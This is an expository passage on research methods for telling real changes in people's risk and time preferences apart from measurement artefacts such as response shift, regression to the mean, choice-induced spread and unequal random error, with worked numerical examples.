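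Suppose a woman rates her willingness to take risks at 7 out of 10 before having a child and at 4 a year afterwards. She used to drink five times a week and now doesn't drink at all. She picks the same coin toss when offered the six options again. The drop in drinking may reflect a lack of free evenings. The lower self-rating may mean that the word "risk" now makes her think of dangers to her child, or that the family's tighter budget has made her careful. She may have picked the same coin toss because €6 is too little to matter to her family. Since the task is so unreliable, the repeated choice is only weak evidence that her willingness to take risks hasn't changed.

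A cautious researcher would conclude only that her self-rating and her drinking changed. To claim that her general taste for risk fell, the researcher would need several measures of each type to move in the same direction, including some for which her opportunities stayed the same. Naming the main measure in advance also helps, because a researcher who looks at three measures that hardly agree and reports the one that moved will often find a change.

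Switching measures between occasions makes it harder to tell whether preferences have changed. Holzmeister and Stefan had students do four tasks that measure risk preferences within about 40 minutes, too short a time for most people's tastes to change much. In more than half of the comparisons between two tasks, a student's choices implied different risk preferences, and the spread was similar to what random choices would produce. But the students' ratings of how risky their choices were were related to the risks they had taken, so carelessness does not seem to be the whole explanation. Holzmeister and Stefan point out that nobody can test whether preferences are stable across tasks without assuming that the tasks measure the same thing, or test whether the tasks measure the same thing without assuming that preferences are stable. Using one task throughout avoids this problem, as long as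 the task means the same to people each time.

### Changed use of the scale

In 1979 the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues evaluated a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. The participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards than before, yet in interviews they described the programme as helpful. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace the term "response shift" to this study. Howard's explanation was that the programme had changed the standard by which people judged their own dogmatism. In 1999 the health researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz widened the idea to cover three kinds of change in what a self-rating means. Each could affect a person's answer about her willingness to take risks:

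- Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard. She calls herself a 7, takes up climbing, meets people who climb without ropes, and now calls the same attitude a 5.
- Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of the subject counts. Suppose she would give herself 8 for risks with money and 2 for risks with her health. If both count equally, her general answer is 5. If an illness leads her to give health three-quarters of the weight, the answer is 3.5, although her attitude to each kind of risk is the same.
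- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the subject includes. After a case of identity theft she counts giving her phone number to a website as a risk, which had never occurred to her before.

In research on preferences, recalibration is always a nuisance, but reprioritisation may be what the researcher is studying. If someone turns down a dangerous job because safety now matters more to her than pay, her preference between jobs has changed, much as in Dietrich and List's model of dimensions becoming salient. Ubel, Peeters and Smith made a similar complaint about health research in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"* (2010), arguing that the term lumps together measurement error, such as recalibration, and true causes of a changed quality of life, such as getting used to an illness. Vanier and colleagues define response shift as an effect that occurs when change in the target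 does not fully explain the observed change. The researcher therefore has to state the target first, because under this definition the woman's new weights produce a response shift if the target is her attitude to each kind of risk, but not if the target is the weights.

Random assignment does not solve the problem. Howard (1980) warned in *Response-Shift Bias* that even true experiments can mislead when the treatment changes the standard by which people rate themselves, because only the treated group's standard changes. If a month of personal conversations with a chatbot teaches people to expect more of a listener, they may rate their friends lower than the control group does, even if they value being listened to as much as before. More concrete questions reduce this problem. Vanier and colleagues note that questions that require a judgement, such as how difficult it is to climb a flight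 of stairs, are especially prone to changes in meaning. A count of drinks or a choice between sums of money depends less on a personal standard, but those measures have the other weaknesses already described.

### Testing for measurement invariance

When a questionnaire has several items about the same preference, researchers can check for some of these shifts statistically. They assume that each person's answer to item j on occasion t follows

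answer = aⱼₜ + bⱼₜ × Fₜ + error

Here F is the underlying preference, b (the loading) is how strongly the item responds to it, and a (the intercept) is the answer expected when F is zero. Measurement invariance over time means that a and b are the same on each occasion, so that only F and error can change the answers. The test adds one restriction at a time:

1. The researcher fits the model to both occasions and checks that the same items go together each time. If an item stops belonging with the others, people may have redefined the subject.
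2. Next come equal loadings. If this makes the model fit clearly worse, some item has become more or less closely tied to the preference, which researchers often read as reprioritisation.
3. The researcher then also requires equal intercepts. A clear loss of fit here means that people give higher or lower answers to some item at the same level of F, which points to recalibration.
4. If an item fails, the researcher can let its values differ between occasions and estimate the change in F from the others. If most items fail, there is no sound basis for comparing the averages.

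A stricter version also requires the amount of error to be equal, although comparing averages does not depend on it.

Suppose three items ask about risks with money, at work and in sport, with loadings of 1, 0.8 and 1.2. If F falls by one unit, the average answers should fall by 1, 0.8 and 1.2 points. If they instead fall by 1, 0.8 and 0, the sport item's intercept must have risen by 1.2 for the model to fit. A researcher who lets that intercept differ will estimate that F fell by one unit, but one who skips the test and averages the three answers will report a fall of 0.6 points instead of 1.

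The same figures fit another explanation. F may not have changed at all, the sport item may be sound, and people may have become stricter in how they rate themselves on the other two. The test shows that the three items did not change in proportion to their loadings, but we are assuming that the two items that match are the sound ones. If people had become stricter on all three items in proportion to the loadings, the answers would have fallen by 1, 0.8 and 1.2, and the test would have detected no problem. A pass therefore makes an uneven shift less likely but does not rule out a proportional one. Vanier and colleagues stress that a failure, which indicates a lack of invariance, can have causes other than response shift. Many studies cannot use the test, because most of the self-ratings and frequency reports in Bagaïni and colleagues' collection consist of a single item.

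### The then-test

Howard proposed a simpler remedy that works with one item. After the programme, people rate themselves as they are now and then immediately as they were before it. The second rating is called the then-test. If people use the same standard for both ratings, the difference between the two should be free of recalibration, and the difference between the then-test and the rating they gave before the programme should show how far their standard moved.

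*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* describes an imaginary patient, Bill, who rated his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6. The ordinary comparison shows an improvement of 3 points. Under the then-test, which replaces the 8 with the 6, the improvement is 1 point and the other 2 points count as recalibration.

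This works only if Bill remembers his earlier pain. Vanier and colleagues describe a rival explanation, an implicit theory of change, in which people infer their past state from their present one and a belief about how they must have changed. Someone who expects a course to have helped will recall having been worse before it, even if it did nothing. Preferences seem particularly prone to this error because there are so many popular beliefs about how they change. A father who believes that parenthood makes people cautious may remember himself as more daring than he was when he filled in the first survey.

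Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, checked the then-test's assumptions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud. The patients answered seven questions about their quality of life before radiotherapy, and about six weeks later answered them again for both the present and the past. The researchers coded each answer for five mental steps, such as what the patient took the question to mean and what standard they compared themselves with. If the then-test works, patients should reason more alike in the two ratings made on the same day than in the ordinary before and after ratings. But the coders found slightly more mismatches between the same-day ratings (401 out of 701 comparisons) than between the before and after ratings (382). One woman said she was "a little" tired for both the present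 and the past, but she meant a loss of energy in the first rating and a feeling of being off balance in the second.

The patients' recall was also unreliable. In 102 of 162 answers, the patient's account of the earlier period did not match the original in time frame, content or both. One man who was asked to recall the week before treatment described his life before the cancer diagnosis. The sample was small, and thinking aloud may change how people answer, but the interviewers carefully reminded patients of the day in question, which ordinary surveys seldom do.

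The distortion is sometimes small. In *Assessment of two different types of bias affecting the results*, medical students' then-test ratings of their past skill were less than 0.2 standard deviations below their original ratings, and estimates of how much they had learned barely changed. Researchers have also tried to correct for faulty memory, as *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* did with older hospital patients. But according to *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (2026), a study of knee surgery, no valid method yet separates a changed standard from a faulty memory. The then-test is more useful as a warning than as a correction. If it differs sharply from the original rating, both the simple before-and-after difference and the corrected one are in doubt.

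### Endorsing an old answer

Researchers can show people what they said before instead of relying on their memory. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study had each written a statement in 2023 about how an AI language model should behave. When they saw it again about 22 months later, 488 of the 530 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used such models every day rose from 5% to 32%. Kirk and colleagues take the high level of agreement as a sign that stated preferences for AI behaviour were relatively stable.

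They then invited participants to edit the statement until it reflected their current preferences, and 248 did so. Only 42 people had not endorsed their old answer, so at least 206 of the editors had just said it still represented them. Some edits corrected spelling or grammar, while others softened or removed a rule. Participants therefore seem to have taken "still represents my preferences" to mean something like "broadly right".

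Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has altered their answers, give a stronger reason for doubt. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people fill in a paper survey on moral questions, then used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. Moments later, 69% of participants failed to notice at least one of the reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said. Detection varies with the set-up. Participants in *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) corrected 12% of the altered answers in one experiment and 41% in another. Still, people can endorse a false answer minutes after giving the true one, so if they endorse a real answer from two years ago, that is weak evidence that they would give it again.

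Kirk and colleagues' participants saw their own words, which may be harder to mistake than a mark on a scale. But people may also endorse a statement because they want to seem consistent, or because almost anyone would accept it. Few users would object to an AI that is honest, polite and accurate. To measure how widely acceptable the statements are, a researcher could show some participants a stranger's statement and ask how well it represents them. A 92% endorsement rate for people's own statements would mean little if 85% endorsed a stranger's, but much more if only 30% did. A better test of stability would have people write a new statement before seeing the old one, and then have independent readers compare the two without knowing when each was written. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the later statements were edited copies of the earlier ones, which explains some of the similarity between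 them. Even so, the share of people asking for personalised guidance rose from 42% to 50%.

### How often to measure

Two surveys a year apart can miss a preference that changes from day to day. In *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, Goossens and Knoef (2025) looked for such changes in the Netherlands during the COVID-19 pandemic, collecting answers every day from 2 to 31 March 2020 and again from 7 to 29 December. Their main measure was a task called Convex Time Budgets, in which participants made 20 decisions, each time dividing a hypothetical €10,000 between an earlier and a later date. The interest on the later payment, the delay and the chance that the money would arrive all varied. From these decisions, Goossens and Knoef estimated each person's risk aversion, discount rate (how much less a payment is worth for each year of delay) and present bias (an extra preference for money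 now).

Goossens and Knoef compared the estimates with the daily percentage change in COVID-19 hospital admissions, which was in the news every evening. When admissions rose faster, people were more risk-averse and more patient. When the daily change was 73 percentage points (two standard deviations) higher, the median risk-aversion score was 1.77 rather than 1.69, and the median discount rate was 0.8% a year rather than 2.3%. But the medians for March as a whole and December as a whole were almost the same. Median risk aversion was 1.687 in one wave and 1.688 in the other, and the median discount rates were 2.3% and 2.4%.

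The two results are compatible. If fear rises and falls with the news, the changes largely cancel out over a month. In Schildberg-Hörisch's terms, each person's mean stayed the same while their preferences varied around it. The usual comparison of waves can't distinguish this from preferences that never moved. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of the COVID-19 crisis on economic and social preferences*, found no robust differences between preferences before and during the pandemic, which fits either account. If each wave consists of a single day, researchers can also make the reverse mistake and take a passing state for a lasting change.

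The evidence for daily movement is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Goossens and Knoef count 2,266 individuals, but 246 of these are people from the March sample of 2,020 who answered again in December. Nobody answered every day, so most of the daily movement comes from comparing different people on different days, and people who answer a survey at once may differ from those who put it off. For the people who answered twice, the estimated effects were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant at the 5% level. Everyone who answered on a given day also faced the same national admissions figure, so the study has at most 53 different values of its supposed cause. Across the 30 days of March, the correlations with admissions were between 0.35 and 0.42, and the one for risk aversion narrowly missed significance.

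Simpler measures given to the same people showed no daily change. Goossens and Knoef suggest that these measures were too coarse, which is plausible for risk. One of them was a list of six gambles like the one in Innsbruck, and anyone with a risk-aversion score between 1.16 and 3.46 should choose the second-safest. A person whose score moved from 1.69 to 1.77 would pick the same gamble on both days. But the simpler measures would also show no change if the complicated task had produced a false finding, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

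A better design would question the same people on several days within each wave. The researcher could then estimate how much each person varies from day to day and judge the difference between waves against that. The waves should be days apart if the supposed cause is fear or hunger, and months or years apart if it is parenthood or emigration. But people who face the same 20 decisions every morning get better at them, get bored, or copy the answers they remember from the day before. Copying makes preferences look steadier than they are. Changing the sums and interest rates from day to day makes copying harder, although the researcher must then check that the new versions are equivalent to the old.

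## Separating change from random error

Researchers usually subtract each person's first score from their second to find out whose attitude to risk has changed, and why. This removes whatever stayed the same but keeps the random error from both occasions. The difference can therefore be nearly all error even when each score is fairly reliable.

### The reliability of a difference

Suppose scores have the same variance on both occasions, which we can set to 1, and the same reliability, rel. Each score is then a true part with variance rel plus an error with variance 1 − rel. We assume that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true parts. If r is the correlation between the two scores:

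- The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2r, or 2(1 − r).
- The two errors contribute 2(1 − rel) of this.
- The remainder, 2(rel − r), comes from true change.

Dividing the true part by the total gives

reliability of the difference = (rel − r) / (1 − r)

Self-ratings of risk-taking have an average reliability of about 0.61. If the correlation between two surveys is 0.55, the reliability of the difference is (0.61 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or about 0.13. This means that only about 13% of the variation in measured change reflects real differences in how much people changed, and the rest is error. The share grows as real change builds up, reaching 34% if the correlation falls to 0.41 after ten years.

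This makes causes hard to find. Error multiplies the correlation between change and anything else by the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.37 here. If losing a job had a correlation of 0.5 with true change in risk-taking, the researcher would observe a correlation of about 0.18. Average changes can be measured more precisely, because errors in opposite directions cancel. With the same figures and 1,000 people, the standard error of the average change is only 0.03 standard deviations. If everyone changes by the same amount, the average can shift a lot even though the reliability of the difference is zero, because people don't differ in how much they changed.

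### Regression to the mean

Errors cancel only if the researcher has not selected people by their scores. Suppose self-ratings of risk-taking average 5 with a reliability of 0.61, and nobody changes. People who rated themselves at 9 tend to be bolder than average, but their ratings also tend to have been too high that day. Their next rating will average about 5 + 0.61 × (9 − 5) = 7.4, and this fall of 1.6 points is called regression to the mean. It would make a safety course for reckless drivers look effective if the organisers admitted only the highest scorers, and a course to make timid people bolder look effective if they admitted only the lowest. The usual remedy is to add a comparison group chosen by the same rule, ideally by randomising among those who qualify, because its scores will regress just as far.

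Selection also occurs, less obviously, when researchers sort objects by what people chose. For more than fifty years, this affected one of the best-known experiments on preference change.

### The free-choice experiment

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), the psychologist Jack Brehm tested whether choosing something makes people like it more. He told 225 women students at the University of Minnesota that they were taking part in consumer research. Each woman rated the desirability of eight products, such as a toaster and a portable radio, on an eight-point scale. As payment, Brehm let her choose between two of them. For some women the two products had similar first ratings, and for others the ratings were about two or three points apart. Brehm boxed the chosen product and put it with her belongings. Later she rated all eight again.

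Brehm added the rise in the chosen product's rating to the fall in the rejected one's. Psychologists now call this total the spread of alternatives. Among women who had received no new information about the two products, the spread was 0.92 points after a close choice and 0.62 after an easier one, a difference that could have been due to chance. The difference was clearer among women who had read reports on both products, with spreads of 0.79 and 0.11. Women who received a product as a gift did not come to like it more.

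These results seemed to support the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Brehm's adviser Leon Festinger had developed. According to the theory, someone who chooses a toaster over a radio knows that the radio has good points and the toaster has bad ones. This makes her uncomfortable, more so if the choice was close, and she relieves the discomfort by liking the toaster more and the radio less.

Brehm knew about regression to the mean. He used the products that were not part of a choice to estimate how far ratings drift by themselves, and subtracted that drift from his results. He also excluded 48 women who had chosen the product they had rated lower. Dozens of similar experiments followed. Critics attacked dissonance research on many grounds, but according to *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018), nobody raised a mathematical objection until 2010.

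### What a choice reveals

Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings of chosen and rejected products can spread apart even if nobody's liking changes. Ratings contain error, so a person's choice gives further evidence of what they liked all along. Researchers use that choice to label one product "chosen", and the second rating tends to agree with it because both reflect the same preference.

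Suppose two posters have true values of 5.5 and 4.5 to Dana, but by chance she rates both at 5. She picks the better poster 80% of the time, and her second ratings happen to equal the true values.

| Dana picks | Probability | Chosen poster | Rejected poster | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better poster | 0.8 | 5 → 5.5 | 5 → 4.5 | +1 |
| The worse poster | 0.2 | 5 → 4.5 | 5 → 5.5 | −1 |

The expected spread is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, even though Dana likes each poster as much as before. Error in her second ratings would make the spread vary more but leave its average at 0.6, as long as the error averaged zero. The expected spread would be zero if she chose at random, because +1 and −1 would then be equally likely. It would also be zero if her first ratings contained no error, because two posters rated at 5 would then be equally good.

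A control group that makes no choice doesn't solve the problem. Nobody knows which product its members would have chosen, so researchers measured how much the gap between the higher-rated and lower-rated products widened in each group. Like Brehm, they left out people who had chosen the lower-rated product, about a quarter of the total on average. Those people's first ratings were the most likely to be wrong, and their second ratings were the most likely to reverse the order of the two products. The control group still contains people like them, so the gap widens less in that group even if choosing has no effect. Brehm reported that the ratings of the women he had excluded had, if anything, also moved in the direction of their choice. He found this reassuring, but we would expect the same if their choices had revealed errors in their first ratings.

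Chen and Risen's clearest example is a 2007 experiment by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom. Four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers that they had rated equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third. They took the rejected one 37% of the time, compared with 53% when the experimenter had given them the first sticker instead of letting them choose. Slight preferences that the children already had could explain the 37%, even though it looks as if rejecting a sticker made them like it less. Call the stickers A, B and C. If a child picks A over B, her order of preference is probably ABC, ACB or CAB. C comes before B in two of the three, so a child whose preferences never change should take B about a third of the time, which is close to what the children did.

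### A control group that chooses last

Chen and Risen solved this problem by having the control group choose too, but only after the second ranking. That later choice cannot have affected the ranking, but it still reveals what the person liked. Choosing therefore didn't cause any of the spread in this group, and the extra spread in the group that chose between rankings is an estimate of the effect of choosing.

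In the first study, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice after the first ranking and half after the second. Each student made twelve choices but expected to receive only one of the chosen prints, so perhaps they felt little need to justify any single choice. In the second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The table gives the average spread, measured in places moved.

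| | Choice between the rankings | Choice after both rankings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| Second study | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

About 80% of the spread in the first study and half of it in the second appeared independently of the choice. The difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance in the first study and was borderline significant in the second (p = 0.06). If Chen and Risen had analysed the first study in the old way, they would have found a significant effect of choosing. Both studies were too small to rule out a modest real effect.

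The comparison is fair only if a late choice is as informative about preferences as an early one. If students choose the print they have just ranked higher simply to be consistent, the control group's spread will be too large and the estimated effect of choosing too small. There was little sign of this, as choices contradicted the second ranking about equally often in the two groups (13% and 10%). Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, raise a similar concern about a study of whether the effect lasts. In that study, the control choice came three years after the first session, and people may choose more or less carefully after such a gap.

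Izuma and Murayama also describe an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues that removed the link between preference and choice. Participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown only strings of nonsense. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. When a computer made the choice, ratings did not change. Because the participants' "choices" could not depend on what they already liked, the spurious spread should be absent. However, the effect was only strong enough to pass a one-tailed test.

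### Simulations and a corrected theorem

Izuma and Murayama tested the objection by simulating participants whose true preferences never changed and adding random error to their ratings and choices. They simulated an experiment with 80 items and ten participants 10,000 times. The gap between the ratings of chosen and rejected items widened after choices between equally rated items, but hardly changed after choices between a liked and a disliked item. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* describes the widening in real participants as particularly large when choices are difficult. Random error alone can produce this pattern, which dissonance theory also predicts, so finding it does not support one explanation over the other.

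The size of the spurious spread also depended on the amount of error. Moderate error in the ratings produced the most spread, and noisier choices produced less. This is a problem for studies that compare groups. If people in one country show more spread than people in another, they may be keener to justify their choices, or the two groups' ratings and choices may contain different amounts of error.

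Chen and Risen also offered a theorem that if ratings and choices are both imperfect guides to stable preferences, the average spread must be positive. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that this is not always true. The proof assumes that if someone's ratings of two items differ by a certain gap, the gap will on average be the same the next time, which overlooks regression to the mean. In one of Alós-Ferrer and Shi's examples, the first item is truly worth 1, 2 or 3, the second is worth 2, 3 or 4, and ratings are never more than one point out. Ratings of 0 and 5 are then possible only if the true values are 1 and 4, so the next gap will average 3 instead of 5. If the person picks the better item 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −1.2.

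Alós-Ferrer and Shi did prove the result for items with equal first ratings, like Dana's posters, assuming the errors are independent and some equally rated items differ in true value. In their simulations, the spurious spread was positive when the first ratings were close and negative when they were further apart. They conclude that the design is flawed but that decades of positive results are still informative, since error alone should have produced some negative ones. However, dissonance researchers mostly offer close choices, where the spurious spread tends to be positive, and this weakens the argument. The spurious spread was clearly positive in Chen and Risen's control groups, even though the two prints had started two places apart.

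### What remains after the correction

Izuma and Murayama pooled the four studies that had properly dealt with the problem by 2013. They estimated that choosing increases the spread by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional experiments. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that publication bias explained it. If spreads follow a bell curve in both groups, an effect of 0.40 means a random person from the choice group will show more spread than a random person from the control group about 61% of the time.

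So choosing does seem to change later ratings, but by less than the older experiments suggested. This does not settle whether choosing changes tastes. Someone who remembers taking the toaster may rate it higher to seem consistent, or may conclude from her choice that she must like toasters. One way to avoid relying on ratings is to look for changes within a long series of choices. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports an experiment in which people chose repeatedly among a limited set of items. In the model that best predicted their later choices, an item gains value each time a person chooses it and loses value each time the person rejects it. According to *Does choice change preferences?*, the study of trade-offs in economically important decisions, such as those between good but imperfect options, is an unresolved problem.

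### The persistence of a latent preference

Researchers who have at least three surveys of the same people can separate error from lasting change without running an experiment. Salamanca (2018), in *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences*, a working paper from the Melbourne Institute, does this with two equations:

scoreₜ = Pₜ + errorₜ

Pₜ = α × Pₜ₋₁ + effects of age, income and so on + shockₜ

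P is the latent (unobserved) preference behind the score, and α is how much of it persists from one year to the next. A shock changes the preference itself, so part of the shock carries over into later years, while an error affects only one survey.

If we predict this year's score from last year's, error makes our estimate of α too small. Salamanca corrects for this by also using the score from the year before that. If we leave out age and income and assume that P has a constant variance V, the covariance between scores is αV when they are one year apart and α²V when they are two years apart. Errors in different years are unrelated, so they don't affect either covariance, and dividing the second by the first gives α. For example, scores might have a correlation of 0.68 after one year and 0.66 after two. If the gap between 0.68 and 1 were due to real change at a steady rate, the correlation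 after two years would be 0.68², or 0.46. The actual correlation of 0.66 implies that α is 0.66/0.68, or about 0.97, and that most of the gap is error.

Salamanca applied the method to a yearly survey of Dutch households. Six statements, mostly about investing, measured risk aversion, and ten statements about the future measured patience.

| | Risk aversion | Patience |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,964 | 1,473 |
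| Persistence, ignoring error | 0.670 | 0.636 |
| Persistence net of error | 0.966 | 0.985 |
| Error as a share of the variance in scores | 30% | 36% |

Over five years, the uncorrected yearly persistence of 0.670 would leave a correlation of only 0.14, while the corrected figure of 0.966 would leave 0.84. But even slow change can matter. In Salamanca's simulation, researchers who predicted behaviour from measures of risk aversion more than four years old would have reached the wrong conclusion about how strongly risk aversion affected it.

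Salamanca tests stability by checking whether α could equal 1. The estimate for risk aversion is more than three standard errors below 1, and the estimate for patience is less than one standard error below. Salamanca's main conclusion is that patience is stable and risk aversion changes slowly, but the data are consistent with slow change in both. The patience estimate comes from a smaller sample, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.95 to 1.02. If α were 0.95, patience would be changing faster than risk aversion is estimated to change. Ordinary tests can also mislead when α is close to 1, and two further tests in the same paper mostly reject stability for patience as well.

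Even an α of 1 would not show that preferences are stable. It means that shocks never fade, so large shocks would make people's preferences drift further and further from where they started. Salamanca therefore also estimates the size of the shocks. For risk aversion, their variance was about 5% of the variance in scores, and for patience it was close to zero.

In a yearly survey, this model counts a passing mood as error, as Bagaïni and colleagues' model does, but a misreading that someone repeats every year looks like a stable preference. When Salamanca used half of the statements to correct for error in the other half, the estimates of persistence fell to 0.81 for risk aversion and 0.73 for patience. A likely reason is that this correction does not remove errors shared by all of a person's answers on the same day, such as the effect of their mood.

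A single α also cannot distinguish slow drift from temporary variation around a fixed level. Suppose that 60% of the variance in scores comes from permanent differences between people, 10% from circumstances whose effect halves each year, and 30% from error. The correlation is then 0.65 after one year and 0.625 after two, which gives an α of 0.96 although nobody's long-run level has changed. More years of data would help to tell the two apart, because the correlation would level off at 0.6 in this example but would keep falling under slow drift. Bagaïni and colleagues' model allows for permanent differences of this kind.

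### When only the amount of error changes

So far we have assumed that an influence does not change how much random error people make. If it makes them more careless, their answers can shift in one direction even though their tastes stay the same. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, explain how this happens with a price list, a common way of measuring risk aversion. In each of 20 rows, a person chooses between a coin toss for $300 or nothing and a sure payment, which rises from $0 in the first row to $190 in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payout takes the toss in the first 15 rows, is indifferent at $150, and takes the sure payment in the last four. Someone who ticks boxes at random takes the toss only about ten times, and so appears to dislike risk.

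Suppose a woman who cares only about the average fills in the list without mistakes before having a child. A year later she is short of sleep and picks at random in 40% of the rows. She now takes the toss 80% of the time in the first 15 rows, half the time at $150 and 20% of the time in the last four. She therefore takes the toss an average of 12 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 13.3 times, instead of 15.5. The rows are $10 apart, so a researcher who counts her tosses will infer that she values the toss at $128 instead of $150, and may report that motherhood has made her cautious.

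The direction of this error depends on the list. If the sure payments ran from $110 to $300, the same carelessness would raise the number of tosses from 4.5 to 6.7, and she would seem to have become bolder. Researchers can check for this by giving people both lists. A change of taste should move the results in the same direction on both, while more frequent random choices would move them in opposite directions.

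Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the claim that people with higher cognitive ability are more willing to take risks. They pooled 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible link between ability and risk aversion. Whether random choices on a task looked like caution or boldness could explain the correlations in individual studies. There is also direct evidence of error. Among 672 students in Zurich, those who solved fewer reasoning puzzles were more likely to switch back and forth on a price list. These findings concern differences between people rather than changes within them, but Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues warn that any treatment that reduces attention or motivation could be mistaken for one that changes preferences. They cite an experiment by Cary Deck and colleagues in which a demanding mental task made people worse at maths and more risk-averse.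 More frequent mistakes could explain both results.

Unequal error can also make two ways of asking about the same preference seem to disagree. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether preferences are stable across two methods, rather than over time. In one method, people choose between two options. In the other, they give valuations, such as the sure amount they consider as good as a gamble. Suppose someone truly values a gamble at $12. If the errors in her valuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2, she will state a value below $14 about 84% of the time. If her errors in choosing are twice as large, she will choose a sure $14 over the gamble only 69% of the time, even though her preference is the same.

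Earlier researchers found that people usually seem more cautious in choices than in valuations. Many concluded that people have no stable preferences, or that one of the methods is biased. O'Donoghue and colleagues saw the same pattern in 70–80% of the experiments they collected. Once they allowed for unequal error, they could reject stable preferences in only 20% of 323 earlier experiments and 12% of 424 newer ones. But these tests are not very sensitive. In the newer data, where the same people had made choices and given valuations, a more powerful test rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groupings. Choices looked more cautious than valuations in only about half of the groupings and less cautious in the others. The more powerful test assumes that preferences and errors follow bell curves, so some of the rejections may mean only that this assumption is wrong.

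The same arithmetic applies when an event between two surveys changes the amount of error in people's choices. If an illness doubles the error in someone's choices, the share of occasions on which she takes the sure $14 can fall from 84% to 69%. As long as her errors are equally likely in either direction, more error can move that share toward 50% but not past it. If she used to take the sure payment most of the time and now usually gambles, something other than the amount of error has changed.

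In a group, random error can turn a majority choice into a minority one even when nobody's preference has changed. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer a sure payment and 40% strongly prefer a gamble. If nobody makes mistakes, 60% take the sure payment. Now suppose errors lead the first group to take it only 55% of the time, while the second group, whose preference is stronger, still always gambles. The overall share taking the sure payment falls to 0.6 × 0.55, or 33%.

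Researchers can often separate the two explanations by varying the sure amount. The table shows how often the person who values the gamble at $12 would take each amount. It compares a doubling of her error with a change of taste that raises her valuation to $13.

| Sure amount | Before | Twice the error | Gamble now worth $13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 16% | 31% | 7% |
| $12 | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| $14 | 84% | 69% | 69% |

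Researchers cannot distinguish extra random error from a greater liking for the gamble if their survey offers only the $14 payment. Offering $10 as well would help, because extra error would make her accept the $10 more often, whereas a greater liking for the gamble would make her accept it less often.

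## Ruling out causes that move both answers and behaviour

A change in someone's circumstances can alter both their answers and their behaviour without changing their preferences. Suppose a man used to choose €120 in a year over €100 today, but after losing his job he chooses the €100, and his savings shrink. Repeated measurement could rule out random error in both his answers and his behaviour, but he may care about next year as much as he did before and simply need the money for rent. The table lists the main explanations other than a change in preferences, using the example of a person who seems to have become less patient, meaning that they give later outcomes less weight relative to present ones.

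| Rival cause | Effect on answers | Effect on behaviour | Observation that separates it from a change of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and credit | Prefers money now | Saves less, and spends less if the loss is large or lasting | Choices about effort stay the same, and the effect ends when money arrives |
| Beliefs about income or promises | Prefers money now if they expect to be richer later or doubt that a later payment will come | Spends more if they expect to be richer | Their stated expectations changed, and people whose expectations did not change show no effect |
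| Survival expectations | Prefers money now | Spends more and saves less | They expect to die sooner, by enough to explain the size of the effect |
| Risk attitudes | Can seem to prefer money now | Saves more as a precaution | Saving rises while stated patience falls |
| Stress or mood | Prefers money now while it lasts | Spends more or saves less while it lasts | Answers on several days follow the stress and recover with it |
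| Social desirability | Gives the answer that sounds respectable | Changes little in private | Anonymous answers and bank records do not change |

Prices and changed feeds can also move answers and behaviour together, and need tests of their own.

A change in someone's attitude to risk can look like a change in patience. Economists usually describe a risk-averse person as someone to whom each extra euro is worth less than the one before. Suppose a man gives next year's satisfaction a weight of 10/11. If every euro is worth the same to him, €110 in a year is as good as €100 now. If he becomes risk-averse, so that the value of a sum to him is its square root, it takes €121 in a year to match €100 now, because √121 × 10/11 = √100. A researcher who saw the extra he wanted for waiting rise from €10 to €21 might conclude that he had become less patient, although he still gives next year the same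 weight.

### How a shortage of money looks like impatience

Suppose a woman spends €100 in an ordinary week and €50 in the week before payday, and an extra euro is worth twice as much to her when she is spending half as much. Just before payday, a euro today is worth two euros next week to her, even if she cares about both weeks equally, so she will take €10 today over €15 next week.

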